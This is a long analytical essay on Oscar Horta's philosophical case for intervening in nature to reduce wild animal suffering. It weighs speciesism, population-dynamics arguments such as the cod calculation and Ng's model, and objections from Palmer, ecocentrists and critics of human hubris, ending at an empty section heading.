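# Oscar Horta's case for intervening in nature to reduce wild animal suffering

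## Horta's argument that we have reasons to help wild animals

Philosophers use the phrase "wild animal suffering" mainly for suffering from natural causes, such as hunger, disease, weather, parasites and predators. They disagree about whether humans should try to reduce it. Lewis Gompertz suggested in 1824 that we should, and Steve Sapontzis defended a similar idea in the 1980s, but for a long time few others discussed the question.

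Oscar Horta, a professor of moral philosophy at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, has argued for intervention, meaning deliberate human action in nature for the animals' sake. Horta wrote a doctoral thesis on speciesism in 2007 and co-founded Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, in 2012. Horta makes this argument in *What Is Speciesism?* (2010), *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013), *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (2015), *Animal Suffering in Nature* (2017), *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics* (2018) and the book *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022), first published in Spanish in 2017. This account is based on Horta's openly available papers from 2010 to 2018 and a later article on speciesism. It does not cover the article *Animal Suffering in Nature* or the book.

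In the 2018 paper, Horta defends reducing the harms animals suffer in the wild "whenever that can be done without causing more harm to others".

### The terms and the premises

Sentience is the capacity to have good or bad experiences. A sponge, which has no nervous system, lacks it. Vertebrates have it, and Horta reads the evidence as showing that many invertebrates do too.

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970. Horta defines it as the unjustified worse treatment or consideration of those whom people do not class as members of a certain species. Because "unjustified" is part of the definition, one has to show that an attitude is unjustified before calling it speciesist. Horta accepts in the later article that giving humans priority would not be speciesist if some defence of it succeeded.

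People can be speciesist in this sense without hurting any animals. Horta compares speciesism with donors who send money to both Europe and Africa, but more to Europe because they think people with lighter skin matter more. The donors benefit the Africans and still discriminate against them. A vegan who harms no animals but gives only to human causes, because they think our own species comes first, also discriminates. So the charge of speciesism can apply to how people distribute help, which is what matters for animals that nobody is attacking.

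A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a promise to meet a friend gives someone a pro tanto reason to go, but a road accident on the way may give them a stronger reason to stop.

Put together from several papers, the argument looks like this:

1. Sentient animals can fare well or badly, so events and actions can harm or benefit them.
2. An interest does not count for less because its holder belongs to another species.
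3. We have reasons to help humans whom natural events harm, even when no human caused the harm.
4. So we have pro tanto reasons to help wild animals whom natural events harm, wherever the expected good of helping exceeds the expected harm.

Few opponents of intervention dispute premise 1. Premise 3 is part of ordinary morality. Torres (2015), in *The Case for Intervention in Nature on Behalf of Animals*, uses it against the philosopher Tom Regan, who held that predation raises no moral problem because predators are not moral agents. Torres replies that hurricanes and earthquakes are not moral agents either, yet we still think their victims have a right to assistance. Like Horta, Moen (2016) infers that if we owe aid to humans who suffer from natural causes, and reject the view that only humans matter, we owe it to wild animals too.

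These steps do not quite establish the conclusion. Premise 2 rules out species as a relevant difference between a starving deer and an earthquake victim, but another might remain, such as our relationship with each of them. Horta must also assume that no remaining difference removes the reason to help, and most of the serious dispute is about this unstated assumption.

### The argument from relevance

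Horta defends premise 2 in more than one way. People who give humans priority usually point to some attribute, such as intelligence, bonds of solidarity or power. Horta argues that an attribute can justify this priority only if all humans have it and no other animals do. None of the usual candidates meets this condition. Babies and some people with intellectual disabilities have less developed cognitive capacities than some other animals. Some people have nobody who feels solidarity with them, and some are powerless. Anyone who insists that these people count fully has to reject such attributes as the test. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap. It rules out the usual criteria but does not establish what should replace them.

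The argument from relevance is meant to supply the replacement criterion. It holds that a decision should depend on what is relevant to the thing being decided. When we decide who is morally considerable, we are deciding whom to take into account when our acts and omissions could harm or benefit someone. Sentience makes an individual open to harm or benefit, so moral considerability should depend on sentience rather than species, intelligence or social ties. Similarly, a surgeon deciding who needs an anaesthetic should consider whether the patient would feel the knife, not how the patient did in exams. Faunalytics' *Value Relevance And Who Deserves Our Moral Consideration*, a summary of a 2018 paper in which Horta develops the argument, states the conclusion in its strong form, that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for full moral considerability.

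The argument is more convincing as a case that all sentient animals matter morally than as a case that they matter equally. Someone could agree that they all matter and still hold that a human's pain carries more weight than a similar pain in a trout. Horta can defend equal weight with another argument, from impartiality. He thinks nobody answering honestly would choose a world that favours humans over one that does not if they were going to live through every animal's life in turn, humans included.

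But the case for helping does not require giving animals' interests the same weight as humans'. In the 2013 paper, Horta observes that a "hands off" policy, which we would find unacceptable for humans, is hard to defend even if animals' interests have only "non-trivial moral importance". Premise 2 can therefore be weakened to a claim most people believe, that an animal's agony matters a fair amount, and it will still follow that we have reasons to help. Those reasons will be weaker, and other considerations will outweigh them more often.

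### From one duck to a whole population

Catia Faria, who shares Horta's position, discusses a duck rescue in *Should we intervene in nature to help animals?*, a guest post on an Oxford ethics blog. A man in Norway saved a duck trapped under the ice of a lake, and people on social media celebrated him as a hero. Faria asks whether he simply did what he ought to have done.

The premises apply easily here and give the man a reason to help the duck, with very little to weigh against it. The duck is sentient, and drowning in freezing water is bad for it. If a child had been under the ice, nobody would have asked whether a human had caused the accident before pulling the child out. The rescue involves some effort and perhaps some risk. As a possible harm to others, a reader of the post brought up the millions of microorganisms that would have fed on the duck's body. Faria replied that microorganisms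 are not sentient, so losing this food does not harm them in a morally relevant sense. A fox that might have found the carcass could be harmed, but losing one meal is a smaller harm than the duck's death.

Now suppose that a painful and lethal disease is spreading through a herd of deer and that a vaccine exists. Several countries already vaccinate wild animals against diseases such as rabies and tuberculosis, though Horta notes that they do so mainly to benefit humans. Each deer's interest in escaping the disease is like the duck's interest in escaping the ice, and it is no weaker because a thousand other deer share it. The 2013 paper makes this point about food, arguing that if it is right to feed one starving animal, no plausible account of what animals would prefer with better information forbids feeding a starving population. The deer may well run from the people with the vaccine, but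 a stray dog also resists its rescuers. Horta attributes the dog's resistance to fear of harm, since it would accept the help if it understood its purpose.

Larger interventions do have more side effects to consider. Deer that survive the disease go on to eat and breed. Suppose vaccination would spare 1,000 deer a painful death, but with a one-in-five chance that the larger herd exhausts its winter forage and 2,000 deer starve. If the deaths are about equally bad, the expected harm is 400 deaths against 1,000 averted, so there is still reason to vaccinate. If the chance of famine is one in two, the expected harm rises to 1,000 deaths and cancels the gain. Helping a single duck doesn't require this calculation. A vaccination programme also uses money that could be spent on something else, and since the reason to help is only pro tanto, a better use of the money can outweigh it.

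In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka support vaccinating a population against a lethal epidemic but oppose altering food chains to prevent mass starvation, even where people could do so harmlessly by supplying contraceptives along with the food. They base this distinction on respect for wild animal communities, which they compare to sovereign nations. Horta rejects the distinction. He argues that if the starving animals have the same interest as the sick ones and the harmful side effects are taken care of, nothing about the individual animals justifies helping only one group.

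### Palmer's objection: not harming and helping

Many people think it is wrong to hurt a wild animal but feel no obligation to rescue one. Clare Palmer, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, defends this position in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) and in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (2015). Palmer accepts that sentient animals matter morally. She also thinks we can reasonably expect some repeatable measures, such as vaccination against extremely painful diseases, to relieve more suffering than they cause, but she holds that we would still not be required to carry them out. Her argument does not appeal to the value of wilderness.

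Harming someone makes them worse off than they would have been without us, while failing to help leaves them as they would have been anyway. Palmer holds that we have a duty not to harm any human or animal, but no general duty to make sacrifices to benefit them. In her view, duties to help come from particular histories and relationships. Parents owe care to their children because they brought dependent beings into the world, and people who breed or capture animals take on a similar obligation. Truly wild animals have no such history with us, so we may free them from snowdrifts or bring them water in a drought, but we are not obliged to.

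In *Palmer, Ch 8*, his notes on the 2010 book, Ned Hettinger illustrates this with two injured squirrels. We owe assistance to the one hit by a car, while helping the one with a natural injury is desirable but not required.

If the duty to help depends on a shared history, it seems that someone in Spain would have no duty to help a stranger in Bangladesh. Palmer answers that the duty arises because social and economic structures now connect virtually all humans, benefiting some people while causing suffering to others.

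Faria (2015), in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, replies that the answer does not cover all the cases it needs to. Human structures do not cause earthquakes or many diseases, yet we think we should help their victims. If the relevant ties are instead things like communication, cooperation and reciprocity, some people with severe disabilities lack them. In the discussion under her blog post, Faria combined these points in the example of a starving, disabled child in an isolated community, whose situation no outsider has affected and who could never reciprocate. Palmer's account seems to imply that we owe this child nothing.

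Faria also imagines a choice between two buttons. Button A makes every human immune to all lethal cancers, and button B does the same only for humans with whom we have morally relevant entanglements. Pressing either button is equally demanding. Faria argues that Palmer's view requires us to press B but permits us not to press A, which most people would find odd. Faria's explanation is that the cause of a harm does not affect how much the victim has at stake. For example, a leg broken by a falling tree hurts as much as one broken by an attacker.

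Palmer could accept the verdict on the isolated child, but this would be hard to reconcile with her own view of purely negative rights. She calls a theory that contains only duties not to harm incomplete because it would not oblige us to pull a drowning child from a shallow pond. Alternatively, she could say that relationships affect how strong a duty of assistance is, but not whether there is one. Faria quotes Palmer mentioning this possibility in 2013 without developing it, and points out that it differs from Palmer's own view. It also seems more plausible, because it explains why parents owe more to their own children and still leaves a reason to save a stranger's child from malaria. If this view is right, Horta's unstated step holds in a modest form, in which the lack of a shared history weakens our reasons to help wild animals but does not cancel them.

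Palmer grants that humans may have obligations to the many wild animals affected by climate change and the spread of farms and cities, though weaker ones than those created by breeding an animal for dependence. This complicates her position, because her exemption covers fewer animals as humans alter more of the planet.

In the duck's case, Horta and Palmer might both be right, since there can be a reason to free it even if walking past is not wrong. But they clearly conflict over larger projects. Palmer says we have no reason to try to reduce overall suffering in nature by managing it differently, even if we could succeed.

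### What kind of ethical theory the argument needs

Horta's conclusion does not support interventions that we should expect to do more harm than good, and critics agree with him on this point. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) accept that we should prevent suffering in the wild if we could do so without risking ecological disaster. They deny only that we are in a position to do so on a large scale.

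The argument does not depend on utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing. Horta claims in the 2015 paper that we have reasons to help "no matter what approach we take to ethics", because any plausible theory must aim in some way at a better world. This is slightly too strong, since a theory consisting only of negative rights would give us no such reasons. But most theories leave some room for helping others. Egalitarians and prioritarians, who give special importance to those who are worst off, have if anything more reason than utilitarians to help an animal whose life is going terribly. Horta also expects some deontologists, virtue ethicists and care ethicists to agree that we have reasons to help.

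As Horta says, the argument also works whether or not suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, since a duck under the ice needs help even if most ducks live well. The balance of suffering and happiness matters more for how much we must give up to help. Faria notes that on some non-consequentialist views, help that requires a real sacrifice is optional unless the situation is catastrophic. For people who hold such a view, whether large-scale help is a duty or a kindness depends on how bad life in the wild is.

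## Whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature

Horta thinks that life goes badly for most animals born in the wild. Many people know that wild animals starve, fall ill and kill one another, but see these as occasional misfortunes in lives that are mostly good. Horta calls the belief that happiness outweighs suffering in the wild the idyllic view of nature. He thinks people hold it partly because they usually picture large adult mammals, such as elephants and gazelles. A gazelle that dies painfully may have had years with a good deal of pleasure first, but most animals are much smaller and die long before adulthood.

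### Why most young animals die

Many species produce far more young than can survive. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs, and Horta's 2015 paper gives a figure of up to 300 million for the sunfish. If a population stays roughly the same size, each pair leaves on average only two offspring that reach adulthood, so if a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs, about 9,998 will not reach adulthood.

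Many animals have huge numbers of young. Some of these young die before they can feel anything, but many others become sentient and soon starve or are killed by predators. Horta argues that such deaths are usually painful and that the animals have had little time to enjoy anything, so their lives contain more suffering than happiness. Since animals like these are the great majority of those that come into existence, he concludes that suffering vastly outweighs happiness in nature. He does not find this surprising, because natural selection favours whatever passes on genes, and having a huge number of young is often a good way to do that, however the young fare.

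Slow breeders lose most of their young too. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, quotes estimates by the writer Fred Hapgood that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a pigeon 150 chicks and a trout 20,000 fry. If two survive in each case, 90% of the cubs, almost 99% of the chicks and 99.99% of the fry die. Parental care does not prevent these losses. Animal Ethics' *Population dynamics and animal suffering* (2023) cites studies of deer, moose, sheep and birds in which the young often die at higher rates than adults.

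This is hard to dispute as a claim about deaths. To reach a conclusion about welfare, Horta must also assume that enough of the young are sentient when they die, that dying is bad enough to outweigh whatever they enjoyed before, and that the survivors' happiness does not offset the net harm to those that die young.

### The Verhulst equation

Horta's 2010 paper introduces the argument with an equation for population growth that the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

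dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which the population grows or shrinks. The letter r stands for the growth rate per animal when food and space are plentiful, and K for the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain. Suppose K is 2,000 and r is 0.5 a year. A population of 1,000 then grows at a rate of 0.5 × 1,000 × (1 − 1,000/2,000), or 250 animals a year. At 2,000 animals the term in brackets is zero, so growth stops.

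Horta correctly defines K as an environment's carrying capacity, but then mistakenly treats it as determining the survival rate of the young, and infers that a lower K means more deaths. Suppose one pond has room for 100 adult frogs and another for 10,000, and each pair produces 10,000 eggs. When both ponds are full, two eggs per pair reach adulthood, so the survival rate is one in 5,000 in both. The pond with the higher K has more deaths because it has more parents.

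The letters also gave their names to a theory of reproductive strategies from the 1960s. "K-selected" animals have few young and invest a lot in each, while "r-selected" animals have very many and invest little in each. Rethink Priorities' *Life history classification*, an essay by Kim Cuddington, says the theory lost favour with biologists in the early 1990s. The theory placed species on a single line, but the traits involved can vary separately. Sea turtles, for example, are both long-lived and prolific. In a comparison of more than 2,000 species, fecundity was related to other life-history traits in opposite ways in fish and in mammals. Some biologists now prefer schemes with three extremes instead of two, and one such scheme has a category for long-lived animals with very many young, which includes many fish.

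The 2010 paper already calls the two-way division a simplification, and in 2015 Horta says he assumes only that some animals reproduce by having many offspring and others by keeping more of them alive. This is enough for his argument, because when animals have many offspring and the population is stable, most of the young die, whatever biologists call the strategy. But the newer schemes highlight that the few survivors may live for decades, which the label "r-selected" tends to obscure. Any comparison of happiness and suffering has to include those years.

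### The cod calculation

Horta acknowledges that many newly hatched animals may not be sentient and that those that are may suffer only briefly. He uses the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine to argue that so many animals hatch that their total suffering is still great.

Horta assumes a million adult cod that each lay 2 million eggs, which makes 2 trillion eggs. He gives each egg a 0.1 chance of becoming a young fish, and each young fish a 0.1 chance of being sentient. That leaves an expected 20 billion sentient young. If each suffers for ten seconds before it dies, the total is 200 billion seconds, or about 6,338 years of suffering, every time the cod spawn. Over sixty years, the total for this one species in one place is about 380,000 years.

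These figures leave out the adults. The following comparison is not in Horta's paper. In the year that the young suffer for a combined 6,338 years, a million adult cod live a combined million years, about 158 times as long. Duration alone therefore does not show that suffering prevails in this example. The suffering of the young would have to be more than 158 times as intense as the adults' average net happiness (their happiness minus their own suffering) to outweigh it. Since only females lay eggs, Horta's total is probably twice what it should be on his own assumptions, and correcting it would raise the multiple to about 315.

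It is not absurd to suppose that the suffering is 158 times as intense as the adults' happiness. At that ratio, ten seconds of dying would offset 26 minutes of an adult cod's ordinary life, and someone might well refuse to spend ten seconds in a predator's jaws in return for 26 minutes of mild contentment. Horta also deliberately chose low estimates. If the young were certainly sentient and took 100 seconds to die, total suffering would be a hundred times greater, and it would need to be only 1.6 times as intense as the adults' happiness to outweigh it. Adult cod also go hungry, fall ill and get hurt. If their lives are no better than neutral on average, any suffering among the young is enough for suffering to outweigh happiness.

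Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, use the same example to argue for the opposite conclusion. They count 2 million eggs and two survivors, with the young suffering for a total of 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, and each survivor living for 16 years. They rate the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the survivors' happiness at only 0.1, and still find that happiness outweighs suffering by a factor of more than eight, though their figures give a factor of about five. They also count only one spawning in a lifetime, whereas Horta's sixty-year total assumes one every year. With six spawnings, the young would suffer for nearly 14 days, against the equivalent of about 12 days of happiness at the same intensity, so suffering would outweigh happiness.

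So the cod example can support either conclusion, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. But Browning and Veit are right that suffering could exceed happiness in most wild animals' lives without exceeding it in the wild as a whole, because some animals live much longer than others.

### Ng's model and its correction

In his 2010 paper, Horta credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with showing why reproductive strategies matter to this question. In 1995 Ng also offered a mathematical argument that suffering should exceed enjoyment in nature. Many later writers cited it, but it contained an error, which Groff and Ng corrected in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019).

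In the model, enjoyment rewards animals for succeeding at reproduction and suffering punishes them for failing. Both feelings use biological resources, and each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the last. A feeling that uses C units has intensity f(C), and n animals fail for each one that succeeds. Natural selection maximises the total incentive, f(C_E) + f(C_S), where C_E and C_S are the resources used for enjoyment and suffering, while holding expected resource use fixed. Because suffering occurs n times as often as enjoyment, raising C_S adds n times as much to expected resource use as raising C_E by the same amount. At the optimum, each failing animal therefore suffers less intensely than each successful one enjoys itself.

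Suffering prevails if the total suffering of the n animals that fail exceeds the enjoyment of the one that succeeds. Ng had concluded that it must, provided that feeling, as a function f of cost, has diminishing returns. The corrected condition is stricter, since the square of f must also have diminishing returns. In a simple illustration that is not from the paper, suppose 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds. If feeling grows with the cube root of cost, total suffering is ten times total enjoyment. If it grows with the square root, the two are equal, and if it grows with cost to the power of two-thirds, enjoyment is a hundred times as great. All three curves have diminishing returns, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes real animals.

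Groff, in a talk of the same title, stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment prevails. It removes Ng's mathematical argument but leaves the more intuitive argument from early deaths, which Horta relies on. Still, the model suggests a possible weakness in that argument, because it predicts that each death involves less suffering in a species where 99 out of 100 young die than in one where 50 out of 100 do.

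Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, argues that this prediction deserves little weight. Gloor finds it plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from protecting their limbs. But a sea turtle that survives its dangerous first weeks may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years, so it benefits from a strong sense of pain. There is no reason to expect that sense to begin working only after those weeks. Hunger cannot fade merely because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Animals can also suffer for years from parasites or arthritis without any benefit to their fitness. Groff agrees that such evolutionary arguments are speculative.

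The same kind of reasoning can also point towards happiness. A commenter on *Most animals have bad lives*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that for an animal with thousands of young and a tiny chance of breeding, one good meal or mating might be worth a high risk of losing a limb, in which case its pleasures might be strong relative to its pains. The post recommends looking at behaviour instead, and argues that dying fish act as if they are in severe pain. Such behaviour is better evidence of how a death feels than any cost function, but it cannot settle how that death compares with the rest of the animal's life.

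### How bad the lives and deaths are

Horta thinks we can make informed guesses about what wild animals feel from what happens to them. If we couldn't know what they feel, he argues, that would undermine the idyllic view of nature as much as his own. Browning and Veit accept that we can make such guesses but think Horta and others have counted the bad things in animals' lives much more carefully than the good ones.

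Browning and Veit point out that predators often kill quickly, since prey that survives the first bite may escape. Shock may also dull the pain. In one experiment, rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reversed the effect. Animals that feel hunger also enjoy eating, and those that get cold enjoy warming up. Young animals play and explore, and Browning and Veit suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good.

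Katz thinks these points justify agnosticism, but not optimism, about whether wild animals' lives are good overall. If hunger comes with the pleasure of eating, the pleasure of discovery presumably comes with boredom. People in wars and famines also have moments of relief and comfort, but we do not conclude that their situation is acceptable. The shock response may help a gazelle, but it helps a starving young fish less.

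Doubts about whether very young animals are sentient are more damaging to Horta's argument. Browning and Veit suggest that natural selection might not equip larvae with full sentience if their survival is mostly a matter of luck. In the 2015 paper, Horta grants that many of the young are not sentient, that some have only faint experiences, and that others die quickly or enjoy something before they die. He replies that mild suffering still counts and adds up to a great deal across a huge number of animals. But mild pleasures add up too. A larva that can suffer faintly when it dies may also faintly enjoy feeding, and the adults' years of mild contentment count as well.

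Death rates do not measure welfare. Hecht (2021), in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare*, argues that we cannot treat a short life as a fixed fraction of a long one, since animals face different conditions at different ages. For example, a cod's first two weeks may be much worse than an average two weeks in a longer cod life. That would support Horta's case, but it would need evidence. Even the Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Five questions about wild animal suffering*, concedes that we lack basic knowledge of how good or bad wild animals' lives are.

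Early death is therefore good evidence that an enormous number of animals suffer, but weaker evidence that suffering outweighs happiness. Horta is too confident when he says that it "vastly outweighs" happiness. The idyllic view of nature has no better support, since it is based mainly on a few unusual species.

### Theories of value and the harm of early death

People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether nature is good or bad on balance. Suppose nine animals each have a welfare of −1 and a tenth has a welfare of +20. A utilitarian would call this outcome good because the total is +11. A sufficientarian, who thinks an outcome cannot be good while some lives fall below an acceptable minimum, would call it bad. So would someone who thinks happiness can never compensate for suffering. Horta observes in the 2015 paper that on views like the last two, the situation in nature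 would be very bad even if terrible lives were uncommon.

He says the same of egalitarianism and prioritarianism, but this is less clear. Someone who cares about equality, or gives extra weight to the worst off, can still think that a large enough gain for others outweighs these concerns, so the verdict depends on how much extra weight the view gives. In the example above, a prioritarian who counted suffering twice as heavily as happiness would get +2, and one who counted it three times as heavily would get −7. The views on which nature is bad regardless of the numbers imply the same about any human society in which some people have miserable lives, so they do not show that nature is unusually bad.

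Horta uses the word "disvalue" for whatever makes an outcome worse, and he thinks it includes early death as well as suffering. He argues that death harms an animal by depriving it of good experiences it would otherwise have had. This is the standard reply to Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm us because we do not experience it. An animal that can have good experiences can be deprived of them even if it has no concept of its own future.

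How much an early death adds to the harm depends on what the animal would otherwise have had. A young cod that escapes one predator will probably meet another soon, so a particular death may deprive it of only a few more days. If those days would have been mostly hunger and fear, it loses nothing good by dying. The worse Horta thinks these short lives are, the less harm he can attribute to each death. The loss is large if he compares the dead cod with one that grows up in safety, but that comparison measures the combined harm of all the dangers the cod faces, not the harm of the one that killed it. Horta's argument does not need early death to count as a separate harm, as he says in the 2010 paper. Katz likewise notes that high death rates would matter even if death itself were harmless, because most deaths in the wild involve suffering.

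### What would change if happiness prevailed

Even if happiness outweighed suffering in nature, there would still be reason to free a duck trapped in ice. But Horta thinks the balance matters in two other ways, mainly for utilitarians. First, someone who thinks nature produces a lot of happiness on balance may be too cautious about changing it. Second, if happiness did outweigh suffering, utilitarians would have a reason to actively conserve nature, even to the detriment of the animals whose lives go badly.

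Browning and Veit argue that the balance of suffering and happiness matters for interventions that change how many animals come to exist, but not for those that improve the lives of animals that exist anyway. Vaccinating deer is worth doing whether or not the average deer has a good life, as long as the side effects are acceptable. Clearing a forest, however, changes how many animals come to exist. If most wild animals had lives worse than no life at all, clearing it might count as a benefit to animals, before considering the animals it kills, its side effects and anything else of value in the forest. If their lives were mostly good, clearing it would be a great loss. Browning and Veit add that even if most lives were bad, improving them would be better than preventing them, because it would create happiness as well as remove suffering.

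Uncertainty about the balance of suffering and happiness is therefore a much bigger problem for plans to reduce wild populations than for plans to treat their diseases. Groff draws a similar lesson from the corrected model and advises pausing before any radical action that assumes suffering outweighs happiness.

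## Objections from hubris and respect for nature

Someone could accept that wild animals suffer terribly and still find it arrogant for humans to take charge of their lives. Critics who call intervention hubris sometimes mean that we know too little to do it well. But they may also mean that we have no right to manage other animals' lives, even if the intervention were certain to work.

Writers often conflate the two complaints. Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* that once humans stop being tyrants over other species, they should not "try to play God either", which sounds like the moral charge. But in 1973 he had said that interfering would be right if we could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing and suffering, so his real worry seems to be ignorance. In *Harm in the Wild*, Sözmen (2013) considers the moral charge separately and dismisses it in a note, on the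 grounds that refusing to help when help would succeed, just to avoid playing God, would mean giving up much of what we consider moral agency.

The prospect of success does not always give someone the right to act. If a competent adult refuses treatment, a doctor may not force it on them, even if it is sure to work. Critics of intervention need a comparable reason not to intervene, and they have mostly looked for it in the value of nature or in the freedom of the animals themselves.

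### The reply that humans already intervene

In the 2013 paper, Horta points out that humans already intervene in nature on a massive scale through agriculture, industry, fishing, building and mining. He concludes that the dispute is about who should benefit from intervention and why, not about whether it should happen. Conservationists also intervene when they restore habitats, cull some species and bring back others.

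This argument works well against people who accept these activities and object only when the purpose is to help animals. It is hard to see why feeding starving deer would be arrogant if damming a river for electricity isn't.

Some critics are more consistent. Castelló and Santiago-Ávila (2022), in *Conservation after Sovereignty*, argue that conservation itself rests on an assumption of human sovereignty. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, want an end to all new road building, development and resource extraction in wild animals' territory. Horta answers that human expansion will not stop, and that stopping it would be no less ambitious than intervening to help animals. He may be right, but this only shows that the two proposals are about equally feasible. Critics can still hold that both expansion and intervention are arrogant, even if expansion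 continues.

Other critics treat past interference in nature as a reason for restraint. In their view, having already interfered does not entitle us to continue, just as having read half of a friend's letters does not entitle someone to read the rest. Sözmen replies that the damage so far has come from farming, war, commerce and industry carried out without regard for their effects on nature, not from misguided attempts to help. This is a good answer to critics who infer from our record that help would fail, but a weaker one to those who think humans already control too much of the planet, whatever their motives.

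### The wolves of Yellowstone

Conservationists and people concerned with individual animals can disagree even when both accept intervention. Horta's *The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm* discusses the reintroduction of wolves to Yellowstone National Park and proposals to reintroduce them to the Scottish Highlands.

People had killed the last of Yellowstone's original wolves by 1926. In 1995 and 1996 the park brought in 31 wolves from Canada, partly because elk were eating young aspen shoots before they could grow into trees. By 2008 there were 124 wolves. Researchers estimated that each wolf killed about 22 elk a year, which would be about 2,700 in total, and the northern herd shrank by around half or more. The wolves were also meant to protect the trees by frightening the elk. Elk that fear wolves avoid open meadows, where wolves can easily see them, and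 feed in the woods instead. Ecologists call this effect the "ecology of fear". The frightened elk ate worse food and had fewer young. Some willows and aspens did recover, though according to American Scientist's *A Landscape of Fear of Humans*, a competing hypothesis is that they recovered because the beaver population grew.

Horta points out that almost nobody would support such a plan if the wolves killed and terrified humans and left them underfed for the sake of the trees. Supporters must therefore either give up the plan or hold that animals' interests count in a completely different way from ours, a view he considers speciesist. He also finds the Scottish proposals inconsistent. Sheep graze much as deer do, and Scottish sheep farming survives largely on subsidies, yet supporters of wolves there do not first call for removing the sheep. An environmentalist could answer the charge of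 inconsistency by opposing sheep farming as well.

Wolves might benefit other animals on balance. Without predators, deer may multiply until they starve, and wolves reduce the number of coyotes, which kill pronghorn antelope. Horta replies that hungry deer have fewer young, which limits how many starve, and that nobody has studied whether animals are better off overall. He thinks that until someone does, the certain harm to the elk gives us a pro tanto reason to reject the plan. But starvation is also a certain harm wherever a herd has outgrown its food, so the certainty of harm supports rejecting the plan less clearly than he suggests.

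If there are too many deer, contraception is another way to reduce their numbers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefers sterilising prey animals to bringing back their predators. Many environmentalists would object to sterilisation as a further human intrusion and would rather reintroduce wolves. They and Nussbaum could agree on how many deer the Highlands can feed and still want opposite policies.

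Horta and defenders of natural ecosystems sometimes want the same policy for different reasons. In the 2018 paper, he opposes irrigating and planting deserts that have long been dry, and thinks most defenders of natural ecosystems should oppose it too. They would want to keep the desert as it is, while he wants to avoid extra plant growth that would feed more animals that die young. His reason assumes that these animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, which the evidence does not establish. He also suggests that protecting elephants may prevent suffering, since they eat plants that could otherwise feed many smaller animals with large broods. But he notes that whales, which also eat a great deal, fertilise the sea with their faeces and may increase the number of small marine animals.

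### Ecosystems and living things

An ecocentrist could defend the wolves by arguing that the ecosystem matters more than the elk. Ecocentrism is the view that wholes such as ecosystems and species matter morally in themselves. In 1980 the philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended a strong version, which judges an act by whether it helps keep the community of living things intact, stable and beautiful, a standard he took from the conservationist Aldo Leopold. On this version, an animal's moral importance depends on what it contributes to the ecosystem. Torres notes that a bacterium could therefore matter more than a dog, and that predators would matter more than their prey. Torres grants that an animal's ecological role might account for part of its value, but objects that if it accounted for all of it, we could use individuals as mere means.

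Hardly any ecocentrists apply this standard to humans, who disturb ecosystems far more than elk do. Horta names the Finnish writer Pentti Linkola, who supported the mass killing of people for the sake of the environment, as a rare exception. Most ecocentrists, including Callicott in later work, accept that human wellbeing also matters.

Horta's main reply is that if grave human suffering can outweigh the value of an ecosystem, grave animal suffering can too, unless we discriminate by species. He thinks there is so much suffering in the wild that it may well outweigh that value. Critics could avoid this conclusion only by holding that ecosystems take priority over any amount of suffering, which very few people accept when the victims are human.

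The appeal to the amount of suffering will not persuade someone who refuses to add up harms to different individuals. They may think that no number of brief pains in small animals could justify destroying a rainforest, just as no number of headaches could justify killing somebody. The comparison with humans is harder to avoid, because it applies even to a single victim. An ecocentrist who would drain a marsh to save a child from malaria has accepted that one individual's suffering can justify changing an ecosystem, and has to explain why a deer's suffering could not. They might answer that a deer's pain matters less or that we owe more to other humans. As with Palmer's view about relationships, this may weaken the reason to help the deer, but removing that reason would take a further argument.

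Some ecocentrists may see respect for ecosystems as a rule to obey instead of a value to weigh. Horta mentions this possibility in a note and thinks he could adapt his arguments to it, but he does not do so. This leaves a real gap in his case. Most people think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five others with the organs, and someone might also think it is wrong to remake an ecosystem, however many animals would benefit. Even so, the rule would still allow a lot of help, such as freeing a duck from the ice, which does not remake the lake, or vaccinating deer, which may not change a forest much.

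Horta also suggests that if what matters is that ecosystems exist, we could replace one with another that contains less suffering. He concedes that most ecocentrists value the ecosystems we have now, so they are unlikely to accept this.

Biocentrism is the view that every living organism matters morally, whether or not it is sentient. Horta argues that biocentrists should strongly support intervention, though one might expect them to want nature left alone, because they think death is bad for organisms and most organisms die early. He answers the objection that successful intervention might leave fewer organisms alive by saying that biocentrism is about what is good for living things, not how many of them there are.

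This argument is weaker than Horta thinks. Curing a deer of a bacterial infection kills an enormous number of bacteria, and a biocentrist cannot set them aside for lacking sentience, as Faria could. The surviving deer also goes on eating plants. Unless biocentrists rank some organisms above others, as most do, it is hard to find an intervention that prevents more deaths than it causes. Preventing births does not obviously help either. If being alive is the only good and death the only evil, a seedling that dies after three days has still had three days of something good, and it is unclear why its life would be worse than no life. A biocentrist who doesn't add up lives and deaths may think that respecting an organism means letting it pursue its own good without interference, and Horta's claim about early death gives them no reason to intervene.

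### Respect for an independent nature

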